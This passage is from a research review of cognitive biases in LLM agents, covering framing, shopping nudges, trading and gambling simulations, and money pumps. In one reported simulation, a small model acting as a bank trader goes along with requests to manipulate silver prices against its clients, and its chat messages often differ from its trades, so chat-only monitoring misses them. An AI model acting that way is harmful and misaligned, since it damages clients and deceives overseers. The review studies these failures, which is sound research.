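The last column is a true framing test. One product's description said that nine out of ten buyers keep it, and the other's said that one out of ten returns it. The return rate is the same and there is no gamble, so this is attribute framing. The wording had no effect on Llama or Jev and little effect on GPT-4o-mini, although other framing tests affected that model strongly. A model's result on one framing test is evidently a poor guide to its result on another.

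GPT-4o's 22.3% is harder to interpret. At equal prices, it chose the product that buyers "keep" only 72% of the time. A 10% price difference normally decides its choices, so if the wording consistently had the effect of a 22% price difference, that share should have been close to 100%. The wording may have decided the choice for some pairs of headphones and hardly mattered for others. Other rewordings, such as a fraction in place of a percentage, had no effect on GPT-4o.

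### Agents that operate a screen

Reasoning made GPT-5 less likely to accept defaults in the prize game. In *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents*, Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2026) asked whether reasoning protects against every kind of nudge. Some psychologists distinguish automatic nudges, which work without much thought, from reflective ones, which give people something to think about. Halimeh and colleagues expected reasoning to weaken automatic nudges and strengthen reflective ones.

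Researchers rebuilt an online grocery shop that had been used in an experiment with people. The agents controlled a web browser and bought one of two products in each of six categories, such as bread, milk and coffee beans. In one version of the shop, one product in each category was already selected (an automatic nudge). In another, a label said that one product had the highest customer satisfaction (a reflective nudge). The nudge favoured each product equally often, so agents that ignored it would choose the favoured product about 50% of the time. Six models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic made 3,600 shopping trips, half with reasoning off and half with reasoning set to high.

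| Shop | Favoured product chosen, no reasoning (%) | Favoured product chosen, high reasoning (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No nudge | about 50 | about 50 |
| Product already selected | 92 | 86 |
| Satisfaction label | 96 | 98 |

Both changes are in the predicted direction, but they are small compared with the effects of the nudges, and they vary by model. Reasoning lowered Gemini 3.5 Flash's acceptance of preselected products from 84% to 48%. That fall alone is enough to lower a simple average of six models by 6 points, as much as the whole decline in the table. The increase in following the label came mostly from smaller models such as GPT-5.4-mini, which rose from 91% to 99% with reasoning. Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed the label every time even without reasoning, so its rate could not rise.

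Halimeh and colleagues conclude that reasoning redirects an agent's susceptibility instead of reducing it. But the two nudges also differ in how informative they are. Customer satisfaction is relevant to which milk to buy, so an agent that thinks about the choice should give it weight, while a preselected box is little evidence about the milk. With only one nudge of each kind, the experiment can't show whether the effect of reasoning depends on how automatically a nudge works or on how informative it is. The prize game favours the second explanation, because GPT-5 became less likely to follow an early suggestion as it reasoned more, and that suggestion was something to think about but came from a random draw.

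### Is a label evidence of quality?

The same doubt applies to most of the labels in these experiments. When two products look identical and one is labelled a best seller, choosing that one is reasonable if the label is probably true. Buecheler and colleagues accept this and say that their price equivalents for such labels include the value of the information.

Their results give the objection some support. GPT-4o would pay about 22% more for a coffee machine that the relevant experts recommended, but only 1.9% more for one that "audio experts" recommended. Jev never chose the coffee machine that audio experts recommended. For headphones, a claim of over 1,000 customers raised the price GPT-4o would pay by only 1.3%, a tenth of the figure for 10,000. A model that obeyed any sentence that sounded like praise would not make these distinctions. In ABxLab, a single remark that the user distrusted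 experts cancelled most of the lines' effect.

Evidence can't explain all of these results, however. "Keep" and "return" described the same facts, and Halimeh and colleagues' preselected products were no better than the others. It is also unclear how much a best-seller claim should count when the seller writes it, since a dishonest seller can make it as easily as an honest one. A careful buyer would discount the claim unless the shop had checked it. The prompts in ABxLab and in the pricing experiment didn't tell the models who had written the sentences. Telling the models that a coin toss had assigned the labels would help to show whether they treat them as evidence, as it would for gain and loss wording. If they do, the value of the best-seller claim should then fall from 13% to about the neutral sentence's 2%.

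### Discounts from inflated prices

A shop can supply a reference point most directly by showing a crossed-out "was" price. Next to a former price of $199, a price of $60 looks like a gain of $139, even if nobody ever paid $199. Past prices seem to matter to people. In *Personalized Promotions in Practice* (2025), customers who received coupons of random value were less likely to buy with a given discount if they had recently received a better one.

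No published experiment appears to change only the "was" price and measure what agents buy. *Preference Is Not Permission* (2026), a study of when an agent may buy without asking, includes an offer priced just under the user's budget and marked down from about one and a half times that budget. But the offer also ends soon, so the effect of the old price can't be separated from that of the deadline.

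In a practitioner's test, *AI Shopping Agents Bought A Fake Deal 37% Of The Time*, Manic (2026) sent nine models on 6,156 Christmas shopping trips. The models bought an obviously fake deal 37% of the time, and only Claude Opus never did. The purchase rate alone doesn't show why they bought it. To show that an advertised former price acted as a reference point, a test would have to offer the same product at the same current price, with and without the former price. It would also have to tell the agent that the shop had never charged the higher price, since the agent might otherwise take it as a sign of quality.

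Even an agent that doesn't buy anything can pass an invented reference point on to a person. In F-Secure's *cozy sweater cold scam*, an employee of the security company gave ChatGPT a description of a sweater from a fraudulent advertisement. ChatGPT identified the shop and reported that the sweater was on sale for $59.99, down from $199, with six left in stock. It mentioned some negative reviews and recommended paying by credit card, but it repeated the earlier price of $199 as fact.

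## Simulations of agents that trade, gamble and work under pressure

A shopping agent can choose from what is on the page, but an agent that trades or gambles also has a history, such as the price it paid for a share or the money it has lost since the morning. These numbers can act as reference points even when nobody describes anything as a gain or a loss.

The best-known example in human investors is the disposition effect, the habit of selling shares that have risen more readily than shares that have fallen. One explanation, from prospect theory, is that investors use the purchase price as a reference point, avoiding risk when a share is above it and taking risk in the hope of a recovery when it is below. Taxes aside, the purchase price should not matter, because only the share's future performance affects what they will earn.

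### Selling winners in a simulated market

Ouyang and Sui (2026), in *Dissecting AI Trading*, looked for the disposition effect in markets where every trader was a language model. Some markets had 20 copies of one model, and others had 12 copies of each of two models. Each agent started with 100 units of cash and four shares, then traded for 20 rounds. Each round, cash earned 5% interest and each share paid a dividend of 0.40 or 1.00 with equal probability, for an average of 0.70. At the end, the experimenters bought back all shares for 14 units each. A share was therefore always worth 14 units, the amount of cash that would earn the same average income (0.70 / 0.05 = 14). The agents' prompt included this information.

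In each round, the agents wrote plans, forecast the price up to ten rounds ahead and placed orders. Ouyang and Sui counted an agent as a seller if it tried to sell more than it tried to buy, and as holding a gain if the latest price was above the average price it had paid. Agents with a gain were 5.0 percentage points more likely to be sellers, or 3.9 points after adjusting for differences between rounds and between markets.

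The researchers also adjusted for each agent's own forecasts, because selling a share when its price seems likely to fall is not a bias. This reduced the first figure to 1.6 points and the second to 3.3. The effect was still statistically significant, but small.

Ouyang and Sui write that the effect persists across all 14 models, but their estimates pool the models, so its size in each one is unknown. The regression compares each agent with itself across rounds, so an agent whose shares never move between gain and loss adds almost nothing to the estimate. In the markets run by DeepSeek V3, the price stayed close to 14. The pooled estimate therefore probably comes mainly from models in whose markets the price moved a lot.

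The effect of the purchase price is also hard to separate from that of the share's value. The agents received their first four shares for nothing, and the researchers assigned these a purchase price of 14, which is also what a share was worth. Until an agent bought more shares, it held a gain only when the market price was above that value. At a price of 16, the average dividend is a return of 4.4%, less than the 5% on cash, and the holder gets only 14 at the end, so a trader who ignored the purchase price would sell too. The forecasts remove only part of this problem, because they cover market prices and not the final payment. Giving identical agents different purchase prices at the same market price would solve it.

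### Purchase prices and past highs

The reference point for a gain or loss can be the purchase price or another price, such as the share's peak. A share bought at 300 that rose to 450 and then fell to 370 is 70 above its purchase price but 80 below its peak. Hashimoto, Takayanagi and colleagues (2025) studied both reference points in *Agent-Based Simulation of a Financial Market with Large Language Models*.

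The researchers first simulated a market of 1,000 traders that followed fixed rules, then replaced up to five of them with traders for which Llama 3.1 8B decided whether to buy or sell. In one run with five model traders, those traders bought 2,023 times and sold 2,049 times overall, but at new record prices they bought only 102 times and sold 291 times. The researchers hoped to reproduce a pattern from real markets, in which shares near their record high tend to earn less afterwards. The pattern appeared on average, but with five model traders it was smaller than its standard deviation across the five runs. The model traders may have sold at record prices because of the record itself or because they had a gain, since nearly everyone who holds a share at its record price has one.

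A second test separated the two reference points. The agent had bought ten shares at 300, and the current price was up to 65% higher or 39% lower. At each current price, the researchers changed only the past high or low. The table shows how often two of the models sold in 100 trials.

| Situation | GPT-4o | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Gain, price at its record high | 97 | 86 |
| Gain, price below an earlier high | 85 | 87 |
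| Loss, price at its record low | 10 | 7 |
| Loss, price above an earlier low | 13 | 20 |

Whether the agent had a gain or a loss made a difference of 67 to 87 trials, while a past high or low made a difference of at most 13. An earlier high made GPT-4o somewhat less willing to sell, which would be expected if the agent treated the fall from the peak as a loss. Qwen did not show this effect and responded to an earlier low instead. Llama 3.1 8B's results were closer to GPT-4o's.

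This looks like a much stronger disposition effect than the one in Ouyang and Sui's markets, but the prompt exaggerated it. Agents had to buy or sell, so an agent that only wanted to keep a losing share had to buy more. The prompt also asked for a balanced portfolio, but this can't explain the sales, because shares never made up more than about 14% of the agent's wealth. A more serious problem is that an agent that expected the price to return to 300, where the price history began, would also sell after a rise and buy after a fall. Hashimoto and colleagues did not ask the agents for forecasts, so they could not adjust for such expectations.

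### Markets that stay near the fundamental value

In laboratory markets like Ouyang and Sui's, people often push a share's price far above its value, and the price then crashes. Henning, Ojha and colleagues found in *LLM Trading* (2025) that language models mostly did not do this. Their market was nearly the same as Ouyang and Sui's but had 30 rounds instead of 20, and they ran it three times with each of six models and 19 times with people.

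They measured mispricing as the average squared distance between the market price and 14. It was 0.54 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 0.79 for GPT-4o, typical errors of less than one unit. For the average price in the human markets, it was 430, a typical error of about 21 units. GPT-3.5 and Grok-2 had the highest mispricing among the models, at 26 and 17, and some of their price movements resembled human bubbles. Gemini 1.5 Pro instead traded well below 14 before recovering.

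The two studies got different results for some of the same models. In Ouyang and Sui's markets, the squared error was 18.5 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 27.6 for GPT-4o, even though their prompt spelled out how to calculate the share's value. Differences in the prompts and the number of rounds may have contributed. Chance may have too, since Henning and colleagues ran few markets per model, and only one of their three markets with mixed models produced a bubble. But in both studies the errors were smaller than in the human markets. The largest squared error in Ouyang and Sui's study was 114, for Llama 3.1 70B.

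A price near 14 is evidence against bubbles, but not against the disposition effect. If agents with gains are eager to sell and others are willing to buy at 14, the price need not move. If the price never moves, nobody has a gain or a loss, so we can't tell from the market whether the agents would treat the two differently.

### Loss aversion by instruction

Some simulations give agents a loss-averse personality and check whether they behave accordingly. In *Behavioral Consistency Validation for LLM Agents* (Li, Wan and colleagues, 2026), 32 agents traded five American shares at 2024 prices. Every ten trading days, each agent could switch between trading on price patterns and trading on companies' financial statements. Half of the agents had a prompt describing a loss-averse trader. The researchers expected loss-averse agents to stick with a losing style, so an agent scored higher if it kept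 its style after its returns fell.

Agents with the loss-averse prompt scored higher than agents without it in all four models. When one agent from each group was paired at random, the agent with the prompt had the higher score in 76% to 84% of pairs, counting ties as half.

The prompt gave the agents a belief and a set of habits, and the score measured whether they followed them. This result therefore shows that the agents followed the prompt. To show a bias, the same behavior would have to appear in agents without the prompt. Li and colleagues did run such agents and divided them into two random groups, whose scores did not differ. That comparison is a useful check on the scoring method, but it can't show whether the agents were loss averse, because two random groups of the same agents would score alike whether all of them were or none were.

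The models also did not always follow instructions. A prompt to follow the crowd had a significant effect only on Qwen2.5 72B, and a prompt to respond to mispriced shares had no significant effect on any model. So an instruction can produce behaviour that resembles loss aversion, but this needs to be checked for each model.

Such instructions can also affect a whole market. When Ouyang and Sui told every trader to be more loss averse, the price (apparently an average) fell from 16.96 to 14.09, close to the share's true value. An owner might therefore make an agent loss averse on purpose, and a researcher who later tested that agent would be measuring the effect of the owner's prompt.

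### Gambling after a loss

Gamblers who are losing often take larger risks to win their money back, which is called loss chasing. Prospect theory predicts this if the reference point stays at the starting balance, because the gambler then sees any balance below it as a loss.

In *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?*, Lee, Shin and colleagues (2025) gave six models $100 each to play a simulated slot machine. It paid three times the stake with a probability of 30%, so each dollar staked returned 90 cents on average. The best way to keep the money was not to play, though some prompts left out the odds. Each model played 1,600 games with a fixed stake of $10 and 1,600 in which it could choose any stake from $5 to $100. A game ended when the model stopped or went bankrupt.

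Bankruptcy rates ranged from 0% to 3.1% with the fixed stake and from 5% to 72% when the model chose the stake. Part of this increase is unsurprising, because a player who can bet the whole balance can lose it in one round.

Lee and colleagues also measured the share of its remaining balance that a model staked, and how that share changed after a loss. It rose by 58% when the model chose its stakes and by 10% when it did not. But the share rises after a loss even if the stake stays the same. A player who stakes $10 of $100, loses and stakes another $10 has raised the share from 10% to 11.1%, an increase of 11%. If the player stakes $35 both times, the increase is 54%. The measure also counts every fall as zero, so random changes in the stake push the average up. The 58% is therefore not a clean measure of loss chasing. The researchers partly acknowledge this by treating it as a sign of greater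 exposure to risk rather than of larger bets.

A further experiment with Llama 3.1 8B isolated the part of the freedom that mattered:

| Rule for the stake | Games ending in bankruptcy (%) |
|---|---|
| Always $70 | 2 |
| Model picks up to $70 once and keeps it | 5 |
| Model picks up to $70 every round | 85 |
| Model picks up to $100 every round | 80 |

The rate jumped only when the model could choose again after seeing a result. Lee and colleagues conclude that loss chasing happens when the model makes that choice. However, the rule also changed how long the model played. With a fixed stake, it usually stopped at its first loss. When it could change the stake, it played about 16 rounds, and in a game that loses money on average, playing longer is enough to cause more bankruptcies. GPT-4o-mini also lost mainly because it kept playing. With a limit of $70, it staked an average of only $15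 to $20 over 17 to 20 rounds. These models kept gambling after losses, which is one form of loss chasing, but there is less evidence that they raised their stakes to recover the money.

In a second game, the models chose between leaving with their money and taking one of three gambles, all of which lost money on average. Asking them to set a target balance raised the bankruptcy rate from about 19% to 36%. Telling them to maximise the final balance did not have this effect. A target can act as a reference point, because any balance below it looks like a shortfall. In nearly half of the games with targets, the models raised their target during play, which kept them below the reference point even when they were winning.

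None of these games yields an estimate of λ, because the researchers did not vary the possible gain and the possible loss independently.

### Five wordings of an improper request

*A Push Down the Mountain* (Margolin, 2026) is the broadest test of how wording affects an agent with a long assignment. The agent, Gemma 3 12B, acted as a silver trader at Deutsche Bank. Margolin built the simulation from chats quoted in a lawsuit that accused several banks of fixing the silver price. In each episode, a scripted trader at UBS sent the agent 58 messages dated from 2007 to 2013. The agent also traded on five days in 2011, with market updates every 15 minutes based on real prices.

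The agent's instructions were to serve clients, manage risk and make as much profit as possible. It held its clients' stop orders, which are instructions to sell automatically if the price falls to a set level or buy if it rises to one. On six occasions, UBS asked the agent to help push the price up or down, which could trigger those orders at the clients' expense. Margolin counted the agent as complying if it traded in the requested direction.

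Margolin specified the main test in advance. It had 50 episodes, ten for each of five wordings. All five wordings made the same requests, starting with "Can you help me push silver down?", and four added a reason. The table also shows how often the agent agreed with UBS in chat on days without trading, a measure Margolin added later.

| Wording | Reason added to the first request | Went along (%) | Agreed in chat (%) | Clients' losses ($ million) |
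|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | None | 5 | 20 | 0.76 |
| Loss | Both banks are losing money if silver stays up | 25 | 80 | 1.77 |
| Gain | Both banks make money if silver falls | 10 | 13 | 1.21 |
| Blame | As for loss, and UBS needs the agent to change it | 33 | 69 | 2.81 |
| Credit | As for gain, and the agent's trades will make it happen | 18 | 28 | 1.27 |

The loss, blame and credit wordings raised participation significantly above the neutral rate, but the gain wording did not. Participation was 29% for the loss and blame wordings combined, compared with 14% for the gain and credit wordings combined.

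Almost all of the effect came from the first two requests. The agent went along with 75% and 80% of these under the loss and blame wordings, and with 45% and 40% under gain and credit. It went along with the four later requests four times in 80 under loss and blame, and never under gain and credit. Every episode had the requests in the same order, so the wording may have had less effect over time or the later requests may have been harder to accept.

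The agent's messages often didn't match its trades. Under the loss wording, it agreed in chat to 20 of the 60 requests and went along with 15 in its trades, but only two requests were in both groups. Under the blame wording, it agreed to seven and went along with 20, with no overlap. Someone who monitored only the chat would have missed nearly all the trades that helped UBS.

Margolin then went back to saved points in these episodes and asked the model whether the request was market manipulation. Each of the four wordings that gave a reason lowered the probability of a "yes" from 27% to between 12% and 15%. The gain wording lowered it about as much as the loss wording but hardly raised participation, so a failure to recognise manipulation does not explain why the loss wording raised participation more.

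The saved moments also show why a long assignment can give different results from a single question. Margolin changed the wording of either UBS's latest message or the earlier conversation, then measured the probability that the model's next order would favour UBS. This was 18% with neutral wording throughout. Changing only the latest message raised it to 25–30%, and changing only the earlier conversation raised it to 41% on average. The earlier conversation included the agent's own replies, and replacing these with scripted agreement raised the probability by 15 percentage points in a related test. However, gain wording in the earlier conversation had nearly as much effect as loss wording, so these probabilities do not reproduce the difference in the agent's trades.

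### Pressure from management and from a second bank

In another 30 episodes, UBS used neutral wording and the pressure came from the agent's own managers. In most of these, a memo said either that the desk had lost $4 million and would close after another loss, or that it had made $4 million and would expand after another gain. Some versions also blamed or praised the agent.

Before the first chat of the day, agents with a neutral memo traded an average of 18,000 ounces of silver. Agents with the other memos traded 181,000 to 349,000 ounces, 10 to 19 times as much. The loss memo raised trading most, but good news raised it too. None of the memos clearly increased collusion. The agent went along with none of UBS's 30 requests after the loss memo and one of 30 after the neutral memo.

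This contrast suggests that greater willingness to trade does not by itself make an agent accept an improper request. The contrast does not isolate the effect of wording, because the memos also differed in the reported results and threatened consequences. An agent whose desk will close after another loss has new information as well as a new description of its position.

Margolin also added a second bank that supported each of UBS's requests. This raised participation under the credit wording from 18% to 40% but made no clear difference under the other wordings.

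### Injected states

Margolin also tried to put the model into a "loss" or "gain" state by changing its internal activity. The model first read pages of emotional phrases unrelated to silver, such as "We lost everything" or "We did it together", and Margolin recorded how its activity on each page differed from its activity on a neutral page. Margolin then added that difference to the model's activity throughout new episodes, without showing it the page.

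The results were the opposite of those from the wording. With a loss or blame state, the agent's messages contained refusals of all 60 requests and often threats to report UBS. With a gain or credit state, the agent went along with 32% of requests, compared with 13% when Margolin added nothing, though this difference narrowly missed statistical significance.

UBS's wording probably didn't produce these states. The change from the loss pages had a similarity of only 0.01 to 0.05 to the change from UBS's loss messages, on a scale where 1 means the same direction. When Margolin instead added the state left by UBS's blame messages over whole episodes, the agent went along with 13% of requests, compared with 5% without it and 33% with the words themselves. In another test, adding the direction from UBS's loss messages made the agent less likely to go along, the opposite of what Margolin had predicted.

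The timing of the emotional state also mattered. When Margolin switched on a state only at the moment of one direct request, the agent sold as UBS asked in 37 of 40 replies, compared with one of ten without it. All four states had this effect, including loss and blame. Over a whole episode, the agent's early refusals stayed in the conversation and may have made later refusals more likely. This explanation fits the results from the saved conversations, but the single request came from only one moment in one episode.

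Lee and colleagues' slot-machine experiments give another reason for caution about internal states. When the researchers added the direction that best predicted how aggressively a model would bet, its bets did not change. They did change when the researchers added a direction built from the difference between the model's own bold and cautious bets.

### A second model and the limits of the test

Margolin repeated the test of the five wordings on Mistral's Ministral 3 14B, with five episodes for each wording:

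| Wording | Gemma 3 12B went along (%) | Ministral 3 14B went along (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 5 | 27 |
| Loss | 25 | 23 |
| Gain | 10 | 20 |
| Blame | 33 | 33 |
| Credit | 18 | 13 |

Wording had no clear effect on Ministral, which often complied with requests that gave no added reason. This is weak evidence that wording doesn't affect the model, because its compliance varied widely across five neutral episodes that differed only in random seed. It never complied in three of them, and it complied with 83% and 50% of the requests in the other two. With that much variation, five episodes could be too few to detect a large effect. A third model, Qwen3.5 9B, placed too few orders to test.

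Even with ten episodes per wording, the Gemma runs were enough to reliably detect only differences of about 25 points or more between two wordings. Both models are also small by the standards of 2026, and the simulation covers one market and one legal case. The experiment shows that wording can change what one small model does during a long assignment, but it can't be used to estimate how often this would happen with the models companies now use as agents.

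The added phrases also change more than the framing. The neutral request gives the agent no reason to help, while the loss wording includes a claim that the agent's own bank is losing money. In the market update that Margolin prints from the first request of one episode, the agent held no silver and had made neither a profit nor a loss that day, so the claim was false. Believing the claim would have given the agent a new reason to sell. The comparison between loss and gain wording is fairer, since both give the agent's bank a stake in the price. But already losing money is different from having a chance to make some, so even these two wordings do not describe exactly the same outcome.

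## Whether inconsistent choices can be turned into a sure loss

Wording can push an agent into a single bad trade. If its choices are inconsistent, someone may also be able to run a money pump, taking it through a series of trades that returns it to its original holdings and charging a fee for each one.

### A pump built from two descriptions

Suppose an agent manages a $600,000 fund that is at risk. Its current plan is a gamble with a one-in-three chance of saving the whole fund and a two-in-three chance of saving nothing. For $1,000, a broker offers to replace the gamble with a plan that is certain to save $200,000, and the agent accepts. The broker then describes the new plan as a certain loss of $400,000 and offers, for another $1,000, to exchange it for a one-in-three chance of losing nothing. If the agent accepts again, it has its original gamble back and is $2,000 poorer.

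The choice rates in Chandramouli and Gernand's four scenarios give a rough idea of how often an agent might make both swaps. It makes the first if it prefers the safe option under gain wording, and the second if it prefers the gamble under loss wording. Every run was a new conversation, so the two rates can be multiplied as if the choices were independent. For Llama 4 Maverick without information cards, this gives 0.84 × 0.95, or about 80%.

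| Model | First swap, no cards (%) | Second swap, no cards (%) | Both swaps, no cards (%) | Both swaps, four cards (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84 | 95 | 80 | 32 |
| Qwen3 235B | 98 | 72 | 71 | 10 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 83 | 77 | 64 | 66 |
| GPT-4.1 | 100 | 62 | 62 | 4 |
| GPT-4o | 100 | 41 | 41 | 6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97 | 30 | 29 | 8 |

This is only an illustration, because Chandramouli and Gernand charged no fee and their models did not hold either option beforehand. The options were close in value. In two scenarios they had the same average outcome. In the other two, the safe option saved 200 units and the gamble saved 180 on average, assuming the gamble's chance of success was in the middle of the stated range. A model that is nearly indifferent between the options may switch when the wording changes but not pay a fee to do so.

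An agent that ignored the fee and flipped a coin for each swap would still make both swaps 25% of the time. To isolate the effect of wording, the broker could reverse the descriptions, using loss wording for the first swap and gain wording for the second. Llama 4 Maverick would then complete the circuit in less than 1% of attempts. The difference between the two completion rates always equals the framing gap, which is 79 points for this model.

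A low completion rate does little to protect an agent if the broker can repeat an offer in new conversations. The broker would need to make an average of 2.2 offers to get Llama 4 Maverick to complete a circuit, and 26 for GPT-4.1 with four cards. If offers cost the broker nothing, even 26 may be worth making.

### Fixed and movable reference points

Loss aversion alone does not make an agent vulnerable to this pump. Suppose that the agent always measures gains and losses from the same reference point, such as the $600,000 fund. Each final outcome then has one value, U, however anyone describes it. The agent makes both swaps only if

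U(sure plan − $1,000) > U(gamble)

and

U(gamble − $2,000) > U(sure plan − $1,000).

Together these imply that the agent prefers the gamble with $2,000 less to the gamble itself, which is impossible if it prefers more money to less. Loss aversion only puts a kink in U at the reference point, making it steeper below than above. A loss-averse agent may turn down many good gambles and end up poorer than it could have been, but nobody can get it to accept a series of trades that leaves it where it started with less money.

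The agent must also apply this function to its total holdings. When Tversky and Kahneman's students chose a pair of options that was $10 worse than another available pair, whether they won or lost, they seem to have valued each choice separately, starting from zero both times.

Lanier, Polisson and Quah (2026), in *Revealed preference with optimal transport*, prove a similar result for purchases. In a version of their example, a shopper buys one apple and two pears when apples cost $1 and pears $2, then two apples and one pear when the prices are reversed. Each basket costs $5, but buying them in the opposite order would have cost only $4 each time. A middleman who sells the shopper each basket and buys the other one at the same prices makes $2 in total and ends with the same stock as before. Such a profit is impossible if and only if every purchase can be explained as maximizing one fixed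 utility function minus the price paid. Lanier and colleagues also show that, in the long run, a middleman who knows only how often each price and each basket occurs can profit as much as one who can predict individual purchases.

The framing pump works because the broker can move the reference point. This example assumes that the agent follows prospect theory with an exponent of 0.88 and does not distort probabilities. Under gain wording, it measures outcomes from zero and values the gamble the same as a sure $172,000, so it would pay up to about $28,000 to switch to the plan that saves $200,000. Under loss wording, it measures outcomes from the full $600,000 and would pay up to about $18,000 to return to the gamble, if it disregards the first fee. One full cycle could therefore cost it about $46,000.

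These amounts do not depend on λ, so a model with no loss aversion is just as exposed if wording can move its reference point.

Loss aversion can protect an agent from trades that add up to a sure loss. Suppose it counts what it gives up as a loss and what it receives as a gain. If losses weigh twice as much as gains (λ = 2, with linear values), it will trade only for something worth at least twice as much, so it would refuse to swap two plans of similar value even for free. Models may lack this protection, since Tak and colleagues found that Qwen3-4B set a lower price for selling small items than for buying them.

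### What else the pump needs

Inconsistent choices can be turned into a sure loss only if the agent is willing to pay for each swap. The closest evidence comes from an experiment by Buecheler and colleagues, in which GPT-4o accepted a higher price for headphones that buyers "keep", although the model never had to trade back.

The agent must also fail to notice that its trades are returning it to an earlier position, which is likely if the software around it keeps no record of them. With such a record, a simple rule against trades that restore an earlier position at a lower balance would stop the money pump.

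Finally, the broker must control how the plan is described at both steps. Software could remove that control by rewriting every offer to state both what the plan saves and what it loses. Zhang and colleagues tested a similar remedy for advice.

### Foresight and other replies

Philosophers mostly use money pumps to argue that certain preferences are irrational. In *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), Johan Gustafsson imagines a job candidate in 1955 who prefers a full professorship at $5,000 to an associate professorship at $5,500, and the associate professorship to an assistant professorship at $6,000. But the candidate also prefers the assistant professorship to the full one, because the pay gap between those two is larger. The dean charges $20 for each exchange, first from full to assistant, then from assistant to associate, and then from associate back to full. The candidate ends with the original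 offer and $60 less.

A common reply is that a candidate who knows the whole series of exchanges in advance can avoid the sure loss by reasoning backwards. They know that after becoming an associate professor, they would pay to return to the full professorship, so accepting the second exchange would leave them in their original job and $60 poorer. They prefer to remain an assistant professor, so they stop after the first exchange, having paid $20 for a job they prefer to the original.

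Gustafsson and Wlodek Rabinowicz answer this reply in *A Simpler More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight* (2020), and Gustafsson's book gives a version in which the fee comes first. The dean offers to let the candidate keep the full professorship for $20. If the candidate refuses, the dean offers the associate professorship for free, and if they refuse that, the assistant professorship for free. Accepting any offer ends the series. At the last step, the candidate would take the assistant professorship over the full one. Refusing the middle offer would therefore leave them with the assistant professorship, so they would accept the associate one, which they prefer. Refusing the first offer would then leave them with the associate professorship. They prefer the full professorship less $20 to that, so they pay $20 for a position they could have kept for free by refusing every offer.

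Foresight can stop the framing pump in the same way. An agent that expects to switch back to the gamble under loss wording can see that the first swap would only lead to paying two fees. However, if it can predict this response but not change it, it may instead pay to cancel the later offer of the gamble while it holds the sure plan and reads gain wording, even though it could keep the plan for free by refusing that offer. To predict its response, the agent must also consider both descriptions, which gives it a chance to notice that they describe the same plan.

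Another reply is that an agent can make a plan and stick to it. Gustafsson argues that this fails as a defence of cyclic preferences. It could still work as a practical safeguard, since an owner can write the plan into the software.

Gustafsson also points out that losing money to someone who knows more does not necessarily show irrationality. Rabinowicz likewise describes the bookie in such arguments as knowing no more than the agent. A shopping or trading agent rarely knows what it will be offered next, so a successful money pump might show only that it lacked information. This difference matters for judging whether the agent is rational, but its owner loses the same amount either way.

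Failing a test of rationality does not show that an agent can be exploited for money. The essay *there are no coherence theorems* notes that the standard theorem on expected utility establishes which preferences a utility function can represent, and does not cover exploitation. Showing that an agent can be exploited takes a money-pump argument, which has its own assumptions. Such arguments also apply to some preferences without cycles. Gustafsson constructs money pumps against agents that violate independence, the rule that mixing two gambles with the same third one should not change which is better. The distorted probabilities in prospect theory can violate this rule, so an agent that follows the whole theory can be open to some pumps even if its reference point is fixed.

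Researchers have applied these arguments to language models, though apparently not to framing. Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, reports that Chadwick, Kahng and Kipper constructed money pumps from models' intransitive preferences and sets of losing bets from their inconsistent probabilities. *Evaluating Stability of Unreflective Alignment* (2024) describes a test for cycles in a model's choices between resources, after which the model was asked whether it wanted to change its preferences to remove them. No published experiment appears to have had a model pay a fee at each step of a complete money pump built from gain and loss wording.

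### Bets that lose whatever happens

A Dutch book is a set of bets, each fair by the agent's own stated probabilities, that together lose money whatever happens. It exploits inconsistent probabilities, as a money pump exploits inconsistent preferences. In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) looked for such bets in models' forecasts of share prices.

In one case, a model gave a 40.00% chance that a share would fall the next day by no more than a typical daily movement, and a 38.33% chance that it would rise by less than that or stay level. These add up to 78.33%, but the model gave an 81.67% chance that one or the other would happen. Suppose a bet on an event costs the model's stated probability in dollars and pays $1 if the event happens. A bettor can buy the first two bets from the model for 78.33 cents and sell it the combined bet for 81.67 cents. If the share's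 movement is within the range, the bettor collects $1 and pays out $1. Otherwise, none of the bets pays out. The bettor keeps 3.34 cents either way, which is about 1.1% of the $3 staked on the three bets.

Andrews and Sarkar tested whether models' probabilities could be turned into a sure loss on 100 stock-days, each a particular share on a particular date in late 2025. They gave the models the share's previous 60 daily returns but not its name. They divided the next day's possible returns into four ranges, which can be combined into 14 events that are neither impossible nor certain. The models gave each event's probability in a separate conversation, and a computer then found the set of bets against those probabilities with the largest guaranteed profit.

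For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the average profit was 0.2% of stakes. This means that, on average, changing each of the 14 probabilities by at most 0.2 percentage points would have made them consistent. The profit was at least 1% on only six of the 100 stock-days, so a margin of one cent on each $1 bet would have protected the model on the other 94.

But Andrews and Sarkar had chosen GPT-OSS-120B for closer study because it seemed especially consistent, and it had the lowest profit of the 15 models. Mistral Small 3.2 had the highest, at 20%. Accuracy varied much less, with the average squared error of the forecasts ranging from 0.197 to 0.216, although the more consistent models tended to be more accurate.

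Randomness explains little of GPT-OSS-120B's inconsistency, because 95% of its answers were the same in all five repetitions. When it gave all 14 probabilities in one reply, the profit fell to about what rounding would cause. Like the framing pump, the Dutch book depends on the model seeing each offer separately.

Irrelevant remarks increased the inconsistency, in some cases to about ten times its size. Two of the remarks contained a possible anchor. One was that the user's phone battery was at 70%, and the other was that the user knew little about forecasting but had a gut feeling of around 70%. Anchoring alone can produce a Dutch book. Suppose that a model's own estimate for an event is 50%, and that the anchor moves it a tenth of the way towards 70%, to 52%. If the same happens when the model is asked about the event not happening, the two probabilities add up to 104%. A bettor who sells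 the model both bets, each paying $1 if it wins, collects $1.04 and pays out $1. However, a remark that the user felt optimistic also caused one of the largest increases, so anchoring cannot explain the whole effect.

Nobody bet against the models, and consistent forecasts can still be bad. For example, a model that was certain every share would rise by 150% tomorrow would be perfectly consistent. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (2026) raises a similar concern about comparing models of different sizes, because some of the apparent improvement in larger models came from confident but uninformative answers.

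The same work shows that training can reduce exploitability. On statements and their negations, median exploitability was 0.282 after ordinary training, 0.118 after adding a term that rewarded accurate probabilities, and 0.0015 after adding a simulated trader that bet against inconsistent answers.

### Whether models rank options consistently

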